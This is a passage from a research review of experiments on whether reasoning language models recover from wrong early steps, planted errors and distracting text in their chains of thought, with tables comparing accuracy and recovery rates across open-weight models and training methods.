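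Matching budgets doesn't remove the selection effect. With the same total limit, a restart succeeds with probability $p$, and by the derivation, failed openings do worse than $p$ on average, so restarting always looks better among solutions already known to have failed. But that outcome isn't known while a solution is still being generated. In the 80/20 example, abandoning every attempt at token 500 replaces an average chance of 50% with a fresh chance of at most 50%, and uses up 500 tokens per attempt. Restarting helps only if there is a way to identify the attempts in the 20% group.

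In September 2026, Bulut ran the most careful restart comparison so far, using solutions chosen regardless of whether they failed. The study tested two small open-weight models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems from the MATH collection that were of intermediate difficulty for them, giving 178 problem-model pairs. For each pair, Bulut generated one solution of up to 16,384 tokens, cut it at positions from 16 to 8,192 tokens, and sampled at least four continuations from each cut. Bulut also sampled fresh attempts with limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

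If $B$ is the continuation's budget and $R(C)$ the success rate of a restart with $C$ tokens (a different quantity from $R_t$ above), the advantage of a prefix of length $t$ is

$$\text{adv}(t) = p(q, s_t; B) - R(t+B)$$

A pair's prefix counted as having real value if continuations from it succeeded at least 75% of the time, beat the matched restart by at least 50 percentage points, and solved a problem that fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not reliably solve. Bulut set these criteria before seeing the results they applied to.

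One of the 178 pairs qualified, with a prefix of 896 tokens and an advantage of 75 points. Two others passed the 50-point margin, but a restart with 4,096 tokens already solved those problems. Counting all 178 pairs makes the result look more lopsided than it is, because a later stretch of text could plausibly have made the difference in only 51 of them. In 84 pairs, continuations never reached a stable 75% from any cut, and in 43 they reached it within the first 16 tokens. One in 51 is still rare, but the margin was demanding, and the estimates are rough because there were only four attempts per restart budget.

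Restarts also showed why the two models failed. Among the 49 problems Bulut added last, leaving out those solved almost at once, the share Ministral-3 solved from scratch rose from 0% to 79% as the limit increased from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Many of Ministral-3's failures at short limits therefore came from running out of tokens, whereas most of the problems Gemma-4 failed were too hard for it at any limit tested.

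A good long prefix mostly let the model reach the same answer with fewer tokens. In 13 of Ministral-3's solutions, continuations became reliably successful only at the last cut. Bulut had measured restarts over the matching range for nine of these, and continuing beat restarting in all nine, by a median of 31 points. For the other four, continuing won twice and tied twice in the nearest available comparisons. But the largest restart Bulut tried reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13 cases.

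Like the falling curve, the nine-out-of-nine result needs caution because its sample was selected by outcome. These solutions entered the comparison because their continuations did well, so the sample favours good openings, whereas a sample of failures favours bad ones. The result shows that a promising prefix is worth keeping, but it is weak evidence about an average prefix.

Bulut also did not select prefixes that contained errors. The classification is meant to find openings that help more than a restart, whereas tunnel vision concerns openings from which a model does worse than a restart. The results count against the idea that single attempts often reach a decisive point that fresh computation couldn't match, but they don't refute the claim that early errors do harm.

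*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) studies a related question in theory, which is when a model can do better by keeping its failed attempts in context than by making independent attempts. As Bulut summarises the result, keeping them brings no lasting benefit unless the model can reliably locate its early errors. Bulut's data fit the case where it cannot, although the theory concerns whole failed attempts and not prefixes.

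### Whether the first tokens reveal the outcome

If a model's first tokens committed it to an answer, those tokens should predict which attempts will fail. Several groups have trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, and reported good predictions from very early text. They usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

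Such a score mixes two kinds of comparison. If $\lambda$ is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which both solutions are to the same problem, then, as Bulut writes it,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A probe that only recognises hard problems gives every attempt at a problem the same rating, so it scores exactly 0.5 within a problem, but it can score very well between problems. With one solution per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled score can't show that the probe has learned anything about the attempt itself.

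Bulut tested this on public data containing 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, written by a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. A probe reading the first four tokens scored 0.849 when solutions to different problems were pooled. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe scored 0.496 when comparing solutions to the same problem. This within-problem score stayed at chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. Rating each attempt by how often the model's other attempts at that problem succeeded gave a pooled score of 0.981 without reading the attempt.

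A later check used probes designed to find differences between attempts at the same problem. It found a small average signal from about token 32, with a best score of 0.556. Separate probes for each problem found strong signals in three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without much reasoning.

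This is good evidence that an attempt's outcome can't be predicted from its first few words, and it agrees with the finding that prefixes of up to 16 tokens hardly change accuracy. It is weaker evidence about tunnel vision over longer stretches, because 512 tokens is only about the first 5% of a 10,000-token chain of thought, and the damage in the truncation experiments often appears later. A linear probe can also miss information that affects what the model writes next.

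### Designs that avoid the problem

The simplest remedy is to choose where to cut each solution without looking at how it ended. Zhou and colleagues did this to study a related question, how often a model loses a correct answer by continuing to think. They cut each solution at the first checkpoint where their 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered correctly if made to answer immediately. Across the resulting 379 cuts, accuracy was 3.6 percentage points lower when the model continued than when it answered immediately. From the 12 cuts whose original solutions had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% from the others.

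Anyone who had studied only those 12 points would have concluded that further thinking makes a model lose about half of its correct answers. The low figure is accurate for those points, since it comes from fresh continuations, but it doesn't describe the model's usual behavior. The losses were concentrated in a few problems.

Researchers could similarly define a wrong beginning by what the text contains. A person or a program would check each beginning for a false step, and the researchers would keep every solution that has one, including those that later reached the correct answer. Accuracy from these beginnings could then be higher or lower than the model's ordinary accuracy, so a drop would be informative. To separate the effect of the false step from the difficulty of the problem, they could compare these beginnings with error-free ones of the same length on the same problem.

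Researchers who keep the truncation test can improve it with little extra work. For each problem, they could cut several failed and several successful solutions at fixed token counts and have the model continue them within the original limit. This would give a curve for each group and the gap between them. Comparing that gap across models on the same problems would show which models' outcomes are settled early. Adding restarts from scratch with matched budgets would show how much the partial solutions help or hurt.

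The other way to avoid the guaranteed decline is to insert the error into the solution. The experimenters then decide which attempts contain a mistake, so the attempts are not selected by their outcome. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the model has to continue from a mistake that it might never have made itself.

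## Which kinds of wrong step do the most damage

Researchers can measure the effect of an error by inserting it into a correct partial solution to a question. They sample a model's continuations with and without the error, and because the rest of the text is the same, they can attribute a drop in accuracy to the error. Cutting off a model's own failed solutions and sampling continuations from there doesn't isolate a cause in this way, since the opening of a failed solution may contain several mistakes or none.

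Planting mistakes makes the test less realistic, because a planted mistake can be cruder than a natural one and easier to notice. It can also be written in an unfamiliar style, and style alone can lower accuracy. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had another language model reword the opening of correct solutions without changing their content. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the errors they inserted. The rewording cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to 7%.

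Researchers also need to place the wrong step inside the model's own reasoning. Most commercial systems don't allow this, so researchers have to put it in the user's message, where the model may treat it as someone else's work. The cleanest tests therefore use open-weight models.

### First steps and the answers they imply

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) first studied models' reasoning without inserting anything into it. They sampled 64 solutions to each of the 60 AIME questions from 2024 and 2025, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach. To judge the first step, they stopped the reasoning there and made the model answer at once. They classed the step as wrong if that answer was wrong.

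The DeepSeek model produced both successful and failed solutions to 38 questions. On these, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first step was wrong. The drop was 43% on questions the model rarely solved and 33% on those it usually solved. The paper doesn't say whether these are relative drops or percentage points. The correlation between a correct first answer and a correct final answer was 0.60.

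Part of that correlation comes from difficulty, because it is calculated across easy and hard questions together. The drops within each difficulty group are better evidence, but they depend on what counts as a wrong step. A solution may not have reached any answer by the first "Alternatively", in which case the forced answer is a guess. For example, Liao and colleagues print an "incorrect" first step from their LaBoR test set that correctly counts the 12 segments of a 2 × 2 grid, considers how to model the problem and stops there.

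A first step that implies the correct answer has often already solved the problem. The 40% drop therefore comes from comparing attempts that already have the answer with attempts that are wrong or unfinished, so even a model that recovered well from errors would show a gap.

They also found that the first step resembles the model's final written summary more closely than later steps do. This is weak evidence of the first step's influence, since both it and the summary tend to begin by restating the problem.

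### Wrong results in correct working

Liao and colleagues isolated an error in a controlled test. They took the summary that a model writes after a correct chain of thought, removed the sentences announcing the final answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain of thought, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. In one example, a length is 100/13 and the answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator. The altered summary has the correct values m = 100 and n = 13, but gives m + n as 103 instead of 113.

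DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer in 94.8% of attempts with the correct text and 28.5% with the altered text. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

These drops are very large for such a small change, but the inserted "first step" is a nearly complete solution. The test therefore shows whether a model rechecks a stated result, but little about how an early choice of strategy affects the answer. In the example, the model only has to add 100 and 13 to recover. The altered line also comes at the end of the inserted argument, although the whole text is placed at the start of the chain of thought. The result can't show that first steps matter most without a comparison where the same error comes later.

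The DeepSeek model wrote about 1,100 tokens after the altered text, so it probably rarely solved the problem again from the beginning. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000, enough for a full second attempt, and still ended with a wrong answer 63% of the time. It also failed in 29% of attempts after the correct text, compared with 5% for the DeepSeek model. Qwen3-8B was more likely to depart from a stated result, which seems to have helped when the result was wrong and hurt when it was right.

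In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared calculation errors with other changes. They altered partial solutions to grade-school word problems in five ways, gave them to 13 models, and tested each alteration on 100 problems.

| Alteration | Example | Average accuracy, original text | Average accuracy, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result of a calculation | 42 + 14 = 54 | 96.4% | 78.4% |
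| Change of unit | 14,400 seconds for 240 minutes | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | "The problem author thinks 40 + 5 = 4" | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | The text jumps to "the answer is" | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant additions | Remarks on a character's year of birth | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Wrong results did the most harm. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of them away. The altered text gave his total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini correctly halved 54 and answered 27, but the right answer is 28. Losses varied widely between models, from nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to 56 and 58 points for the two smallest models.

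A false equation did much less harm when it appeared beside the correct one and the text credited it to someone else. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't show which one reduced the harm. Sometimes a model did not adopt the false equation but still made a different error because of it. In a problem about adding five squats a day, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the question so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45.

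The drop after a change of unit is probably overstated. Many of the questions don't say which unit the answer should be in, so a model could give a correct time in seconds and still be marked wrong.

Many of the planted results were absurd, such as 40 − 7 = 89, which Gemini 3 Flash flagged as a typo. Subtler errors may do more harm. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) altered one to six digits in the results of long calculations and left the working intact. They found that models detected the error more often when more digits were wrong, and suggest that detection may depend on the size of the numerical discrepancy.

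In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The reasoning supplied to it gave 159,973,389,714,262, which is wrong in one digit. The model worked through the multiplication again and got every partial sum right until the last. To expose the error, it only had to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180 correctly, which gives 159,973,388,714,262, but it wrote the supplied total instead.

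Cui and colleagues used only six word problems and a few long sums and products. They put the altered reasoning in the user's message under the label "Below is your previous thought". On the word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered digit whenever they answered, while o3-mini never did. The experiment shows that some models can adopt a wrong result over one they had calculated correctly, but it is too small to establish how often they do.

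### Committing early to a wrong path

A model can find an arithmetic error by redoing one line. A bad strategy is harder to find because every line may still follow from the one before, as in the proofs where InstructGPT took valid but unhelpful steps.

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error on spatial puzzles. In Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands on a grid into a single network, giving each island the required number of bridges. In Undead, the solver places monsters so that the number visible along certain lines of sight, some reflected by mirrors, matches the clues. The study used DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, much larger than most models in this research.

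The control text contained roughly the first 15% of a correct solution. The researchers simulated early commitment by replacing this text with a path that went wrong at the first move, which they cut off before it obviously broke a rule. They used 100 puzzles at each level of difficulty.

| Puzzle | Difficulty | Correct opening | Wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Easy | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| Bridges | Medium | 82.0% | 43.0% |
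| Bridges | Hard | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| Undead | Easy | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Undead | Medium | 44.0% | 26.0% |
| Undead | Hard | 9.0% | 0.0% |

Overall, accuracy fell by 20.8 points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead, so early commitment causes failures on these puzzles. Accuracy did not fall on the easy Bridges boards, probably because a small board has few alternatives to search and the model can quickly undo a bad move.

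Starting with correct moves did not raise accuracy, so losing them can't explain the drop. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 66.2% of Bridges puzzles and 44.7% of Undead puzzles after the correct opening, compared with 74.0% and 44.0% on a separate sample with no opening.

Maniparambil and colleagues also planted smaller errors at the end of the correct opening. A single move that broke a rule lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead. Corrupting the drawn board while leaving the list of moves intact lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on Bridges, which could be due to chance, and 11.7 on Undead.

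They argue that broken rules do more damage because the board and the moves still agree, so there is no contradiction to notice. But the damage from the two errors differs by only about 3 points on Bridges and by almost nothing on Undead, so the data barely support this explanation.

To see how common each error is, the researchers had GPT-5-mini label 455 failed solutions across five puzzle families. Early commitment appeared in 32%, repeated reasoning in 33% and broken rules in 4%. Inserting repeated reasoning, in which the model twice follows a dead end and backs out, lowered accuracy by 4.0 points in one comparison and 5.7 in another. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that repetition is a symptom of searching. With samples of this size, a small effect is still possible.

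The researchers stress that how often an error occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does, but both matter for explaining failures. If the labels are right, broken rules can directly account for only a few of the failures, however damaging each one is. Early commitment is both common and harmful, so it is the more likely cause of many failures, at least for this model and these puzzles.

### Misread questions and wrong topics

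A model can also reason well about the wrong question. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared this with other bad openings in distilled DeepSeek models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their questions concerns a polynomial p(x) of degree 5 with

$$p(n) = \frac{n}{n^2-1} \quad \text{for } n = 2, 3, \dots, 7$$

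and asks for p(8), which is 3/56. They inserted four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- An uninformative thought contains only stock phrases, such as a promise to break the problem down step by step, and no mathematics.
- An irrelevant thought answers a different question altogether, in this case one about photosynthesis.
- A misdirecting thought answers a slightly different question. Here it takes a polynomial of degree 3 with the same formula for n = 2 to 5, and finds p(6) = 1/15, which is correct for that polynomial.
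- An incorrect thought addresses the right question but reaches a wrong answer, in this case 1/9.

The irrelevant thought is off topic, and the misdirecting one is a misreading of the problem. The incorrect thoughts could contain errors of arithmetic, strategy or both. Yang and colleagues took these thoughts from failed solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and did not sort them by type of mistake.

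They first tested whether models could identify these thoughts as unhelpful. They showed each model a question and a thought, and asked, for example, whether the thought solved that question or a different one. The models identified uninformative thoughts best, then irrelevant ones, then misdirecting ones. The larger models were nearly perfect on irrelevant thoughts. All the models did badly on incorrect thoughts, and were much worse at judging them than at solving the same questions.

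Next, they inserted the same thoughts at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue. The questions came from five test sets in mathematics, science and programming, on which the models averaged more than 70% accuracy without an inserted thought. Every kind of thought lowered accuracy, but irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts lowered it most. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, equivalent to a fall from 75% to 6%.

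A model's ability to recognise an error is a poor guide to whether it will recover, because irrelevant thoughts were among the easiest to identify and also among the most damaging. The result for incorrect thoughts is less surprising, since a model that can't identify a solution as wrong has little basis for abandoning it.

The full-length thoughts have the same limitation as the altered summaries, because they end in a final answer that the model can repeat. The researchers also tested the first tenth of each irrelevant and misdirecting thought, which is closer to a wrong beginning. The shortened misdirecting thoughts did less harm than the full ones, but the shortened irrelevant thoughts still lowered accuracy severely.

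Researchers read 30 failures and 30 successes by the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant thoughts were inserted into its reasoning. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the inserted line of reasoning. In the other two, it returned to the real question and then made a mistake. The model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once in all but one of the failures, but these checks covered details within the wrong topic and did not catch that it was answering the wrong question.

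The model noticed the change of topic during its reasoning in only 16 of the 30 successes. In nine others, it returned to the real question when it wrote its final response, and in the remaining five it got the answer by chance. These counts cover only topic errors in one model, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model continues an arithmetic error or a poor strategy.

### Errors inserted into a model's own solution

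Von Recum and colleagues object that the openings in this experiment are unrealistic because none of the text comes from the model's own reasoning on the question. In their view, this makes the test more like an attack through the prompt. They instead inserted errors into each model's own correct solutions. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition problems that every model had solved, along with science and logic problems chosen the same way.

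The researchers cut each solution after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its text and inserted either a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. A model passed if at least five of its eight continuations were correct. On the mathematics problems, most models passed nearly every time, although early insertions did more harm than late ones.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the first, the inserted thought was the only reasoning the model had, and some of the questions were too hard for it. In the second, every model could solve the problems and had its own reasoning up to the point where it was cut off, all of it correct except the altered step.

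Some of the planted errors may also have been harmless. One problem is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front. In the researchers' example of a wrong step, the new number is 500 plus the original, which is 12 less than nine times the original. This step is actually correct and gives 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N = 64.

This is still the fairest comparison between kinds of error, because each insertion affects about one step at the same point in the same solutions. On mathematics, a wrong step, a false fact and a change of topic did similar harm. On the logic problems, the change of topic seems to have been worse. Adding "Wait" after a change of topic at the 10% mark raised the pass rate by an average of 20.5 points, so at least a fifth of the problems must have failed without it. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step or a false fact raised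 the pass rate by only about 1 point.

An unrelated opening also made recovery more expensive. In eight of the nine models, solutions became 9% to 32% longer on average after a wrong step, and 21% to 146% longer after an unrelated opening. (The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote several times as much after every kind of insertion, including correct ones.)

The amount of wrong text may matter as much as the kind of error. Reasoning models usually recovered from one bad step inside their own correct work, but did much worse when the whole opening was wrong. On Bridges, too, an opening that was wrong from the first move lowered accuracy about twice as much as a single illegal move after a correct opening. A wrong start that arises naturally probably falls between these cases, since the model writes it itself and may build on it for hundreds of tokens before anything looks wrong.

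## How recovery differs between models

Models with similar scores on ordinary mathematics tests can differ greatly in how well they recover. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2026) compared 15 open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by interrupting each model's reasoning with a passage about a different problem. Two of the models averaged 81% and 83% on ordinary tests. After the interruption, one reached the right answer 88% of the time and the other only 33%.

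### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal took questions that a model could solve, along with its own correct solutions. They kept the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a solution, then added "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the same model's solution to another question. The model then continued from there. In their example, the question asks for every x satisfying $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, and the inserted passage is about the oldest sample that carbon-14 can date. A model that continues the passage will answer the wrong question, so nobody has to check the inserted reasoning for errors.

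The main comparison uses 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had answered correctly on each of eight attempts. Without the inserted passage, accuracy on these questions would be close to 100%, so the passage causes nearly all the failures. The table gives results for 11 of the models. The ordinary score is a model's average on five mathematics test sets, including AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The R1-Qwen models are the distilled DeepSeek models used in many of the earlier experiments, and the first number before "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

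| Model | Ordinary score | Average recovery | Distraction at the start | Distraction after 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8% | 88.0% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1% | 87.8% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 85.9% | 71.0% | 89.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 91.0% |
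| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 82.5% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 88.5% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 62.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 44.0% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 31.0% |

Average recovery across all 15 models was 74.9%. The model with the best ordinary score, AM-Thinking-32B, had the second-worst recovery, and Li and Goyal conclude that stronger models are often more fragile. The mathematics results only weakly support this. The correlation between ordinary score and recovery is about −0.2, and it disappears without AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B. On programming questions, where average recovery was 59.1%, the correlation is about −0.4, but with 14 models it could still be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a model's ordinary score is a poor predictor of its recovery.

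The differences in recovery between models don't seem to depend on which model wrote the inserted text. When Li and Goyal took the distracting passages from other models, R1-Qwen-1.5B's recovery rate rose by 8 points, and the rates of the other 14 models changed by less than 5 points.

All 15 models did worst when the distraction came at the start. For R1-Qwen-32B, keeping the first 20% of its own solution raised recovery from 21.0% to 70.5%. Most solutions open by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this restatement helps a model recover. They repeated the test, this time always keeping the first paragraph of the original solution, and R1-Qwen-32B's recovery from a distraction at the start rose to 74.5%. Average recovery in this second test was at least 83.5% in 12 models, 79.0% in QwQ-32B and below 60% in AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B.

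The explanation is plausible, but something else probably differed between the original test and the repeat, and it may account for part of the improvement at the start. The first 20% of a solution would normally include its first paragraph, so the change should have made little difference at the later positions. But R1-Qwen-1.5B gained 28 points at the 20% position, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 points at the 80% position.

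Li and Goyal also tested each model on a separate set of questions, including some that it had solved only once in eight attempts. Recovery was lower on this set, at 74.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 18.5% for LIMO-32B, partly because a model can get past the distraction and still fail a hard question. But on the questions that OpenThinker3-1.5B had solved only once in eight attempts, it was right 51.4% of the time after a distraction. It probably did better with the distraction than without because most of these runs also began with part of a solution that had reached the correct answer. The same selection effect, in the opposite direction, makes the openings of failed solutions look harmful.

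Longer distractions hurt some models much more than others. On this second set of questions, Li and Goyal doubled the length of the inserted passage to two fifths of a solution. Across the four positions they tested at both lengths, recovery fell from 36.1% to 22.3% for R1-Qwen-1.5B but stayed at about 72% for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Correcting an error is a different ability

The inserted passage contains no mistake about the original question, so to recover, a model only has to notice that the topic has changed and go back. A wrong assumption about the right question doesn't change the topic, so the model has to work out what is wrong with the assumption.

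The latest version of the study by Liao and colleagues, from October 2025, extends their altered-summary test to seven models. In this test, a model continues from a nearly complete solution that contains one wrong number. Li and Goyal tested six of the same models, so the two abilities can be compared in those six.

| Model | Recovery from a distraction | Accuracy after a correct summary | Accuracy after one wrong number |
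|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 60.6% | 95.4% | 64.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 73.5% | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 69.8% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.4% | 96.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.9% | 71.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.8% | 100.0% | 74.7% |

The altered summaries come from AIME problems, which are harder than most of the questions in the distraction test, so comparing the models' rankings is more informative than comparing their scores. The two rankings have little in common. Qwen3-1.7B escaped almost every distraction but reached the right answer less than half the time after a wrong number. R1-Qwen-32B ranked fifth of the six models on distractions and first on wrong numbers. We therefore can't use Li and Goyal's results to tell which models are good at correcting their own mathematics.

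Models also differ in how much their own first steps matter. The latest version of the paper by Liao and colleagues shows that R1-Qwen-7B's 40% drop in accuracy is a drop of 40 percentage points, from 79.7% after a correct first step to 39.7% after a wrong one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy drops by only 12 points, from 68.5% to 56.7%. Much of that 12-point gap comes from question difficulty, because it shrinks to about 5 points within each of the three difficulty groups.

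Qwen3-8B's final answer seems to depend less on its first step, whether that step is right or wrong. On the hardest questions, it reached the correct final answer only 16.7% of the time after a correct first step, compared with 56.7% for R1-Qwen-7B. This fits its results in the altered-summary test. The comparison is rough because a first step ends at the first "Alternatively", and one model may write that word earlier in its reasoning than another.

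### Larger models are not always better at recovering

Yang and colleagues found that larger models can be worse at recovering from a distraction. They placed the first 10% of a solution to an unrelated question at the start of a model's reasoning. Among the distilled DeepSeek models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size without the passage, but with it the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other families of 7 to 32 billion parameters, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, or less well. The pattern weakened as the passages got longer, and at full length the DeepSeek models of all sizes did about equally badly.

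Larger models did better in other tests. They generally recovered more often when von Recum and colleagues inserted errors and distractions into each model's own correct solutions. In the altered-summary test, the largest model in each family did best, with 85.8% for R1-Qwen-32B and 78.7% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. However, the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did worse than the smallest ones.

The position of the inserted text probably explains part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues always put it at the start, while von Recum and colleagues put it after at least about 10% of the model's own work. Li and Goyal tested both early and late positions. When the distraction came first, the R1-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered 44.0%, 48.5% and 21.0% of the time. When it came after 80% of the solution, they recovered 62.0%, 80.5% and 88.5% of the time, so the largest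 model went from worst to best.

This explanation works for the distilled DeepSeek models, which appear in all these studies, but not for Qwen3. Qwen3's recovery rate fell with size even after a late distraction, from 98.0% with 1.7 billion parameters to 89.5% with 8 billion and 82.5% with 32 billion. Qwen's developers trained the largest of these models with reinforcement learning and the two smaller ones with distillation, so we can't tell from these data whether size itself caused the drop.

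An earlier version of the study by Liao and colleagues included a benchmark called LaBoR, which the latest version omits. It had 53 competition questions, each with a wrong first step written by R1-Qwen-7B. Most of the open-weight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the wrong step than with the question alone, while the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower. Those drops amount to two to six questions, so chance could explain most of the differences between models. The questions were also so hard that even Qwen3-235B-A22B solved only 47.2% of them, which left the weaker models little accuracy to lose.

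### What training changes

LIMO-32B, AM-Thinking-32B and QwQ-32B were all trained from versions of Qwen2.5-32B, but their average recovery was 29%, 33% and 80% respectively. This suggests that the difference comes from their later training. Li and Goyal ran three controlled experiments on smaller models to find out which parts of training affect recovery.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on solutions by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with correct answers. The fine-tuned models did about equally well on MATH-500, whichever model's solutions they were trained on. But after 300 training steps, those trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered from distractions significantly less often than the others. Models with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

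So a student can learn its teacher's weakness from correct solutions alone. Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness lies in the style of reasoning, though they don't identify which feature is responsible. One possible explanation is that teachers differ in how often they make and correct mistakes in their correct solutions. A student would learn less about recovery from a teacher whose correct solutions rarely include a corrected mistake.

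The researchers then tried reinforcement learning on the students of AM-Thinking-32B, starting at step 400, when further imitation had stopped helping. Recovery rose by between 15.3% and 28.9%, while ordinary accuracy rose by between 5.4% and 7.6%, and these students caught up with those of the other two teachers. Li and Goyal suggest that a model sees only successful solutions during imitation, while in reinforcement learning it also sees its own failures and is rewarded for recovering. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so it encourages recovery only when a model goes wrong and then corrects itself within the same attempt.

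The comparison of 15 models also suggests that reinforcement learning can greatly improve recovery but doesn't guarantee that a model will recover well. DeepMath-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which are versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B with additional reinforcement learning, recovered 88.0% and 82.4% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the original. But AM-Thinking-32B, which was distilled on 2.84 million examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, recovered only 33.4% of the time.

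Reinforcement learning can also help models correct errors. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a test with 193 pairs of partial solutions, in which one version in each pair has a single wrong digit in its last step. The researchers excluded continuations with an explicit phrase about rewriting the solution, to make sure the model hadn't just learned a stock response. Recovery from the wrong digit rose from 7.8% before reinforcement learning to between 40.1% and 46.1% after 100 training steps.

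Li and Goyal's remaining experiment tested the effect of heavily filtered training data. LIMO-32B's developers had trained it on only 817 carefully selected examples, on the theory that a few very good examples are enough to teach reasoning. Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on that set, on 600 difficult examples they chose themselves, and on two larger sets of about 8,000 and 8,800 examples. Among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) with similar MATH-500 scores, recovery varied widely when the training set was small and much less when it was large.

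The larger of the two big sets included all of the LIMO examples, so those examples aren't harmful in themselves. The experiment didn't include a small set of randomly chosen examples, so it can't separate the effect of strict selection from that of small size. Still, anyone who trains on so little data and picks a checkpoint by its test score could easily end up with one that recovers badly.

Li and Goyal also tested whether models can build on a good start from another model. They took questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and began its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's solution. On the mathematics questions that were this hard for all ten models, none scored above 9.2%. Scores reached 35.0% on questions chosen separately for each model, but many of the inserted passages already contained the answer. The same kind of help left accuracy at about 98%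 or higher on questions the models could already solve, so the low scores were due to the difficulty of the questions and not to the unfamiliar text.

### What is known about the strongest models

Almost none of this evidence covers the strongest commercial systems, because outsiders can't write into the reasoning of most of them. Yang and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this reason.

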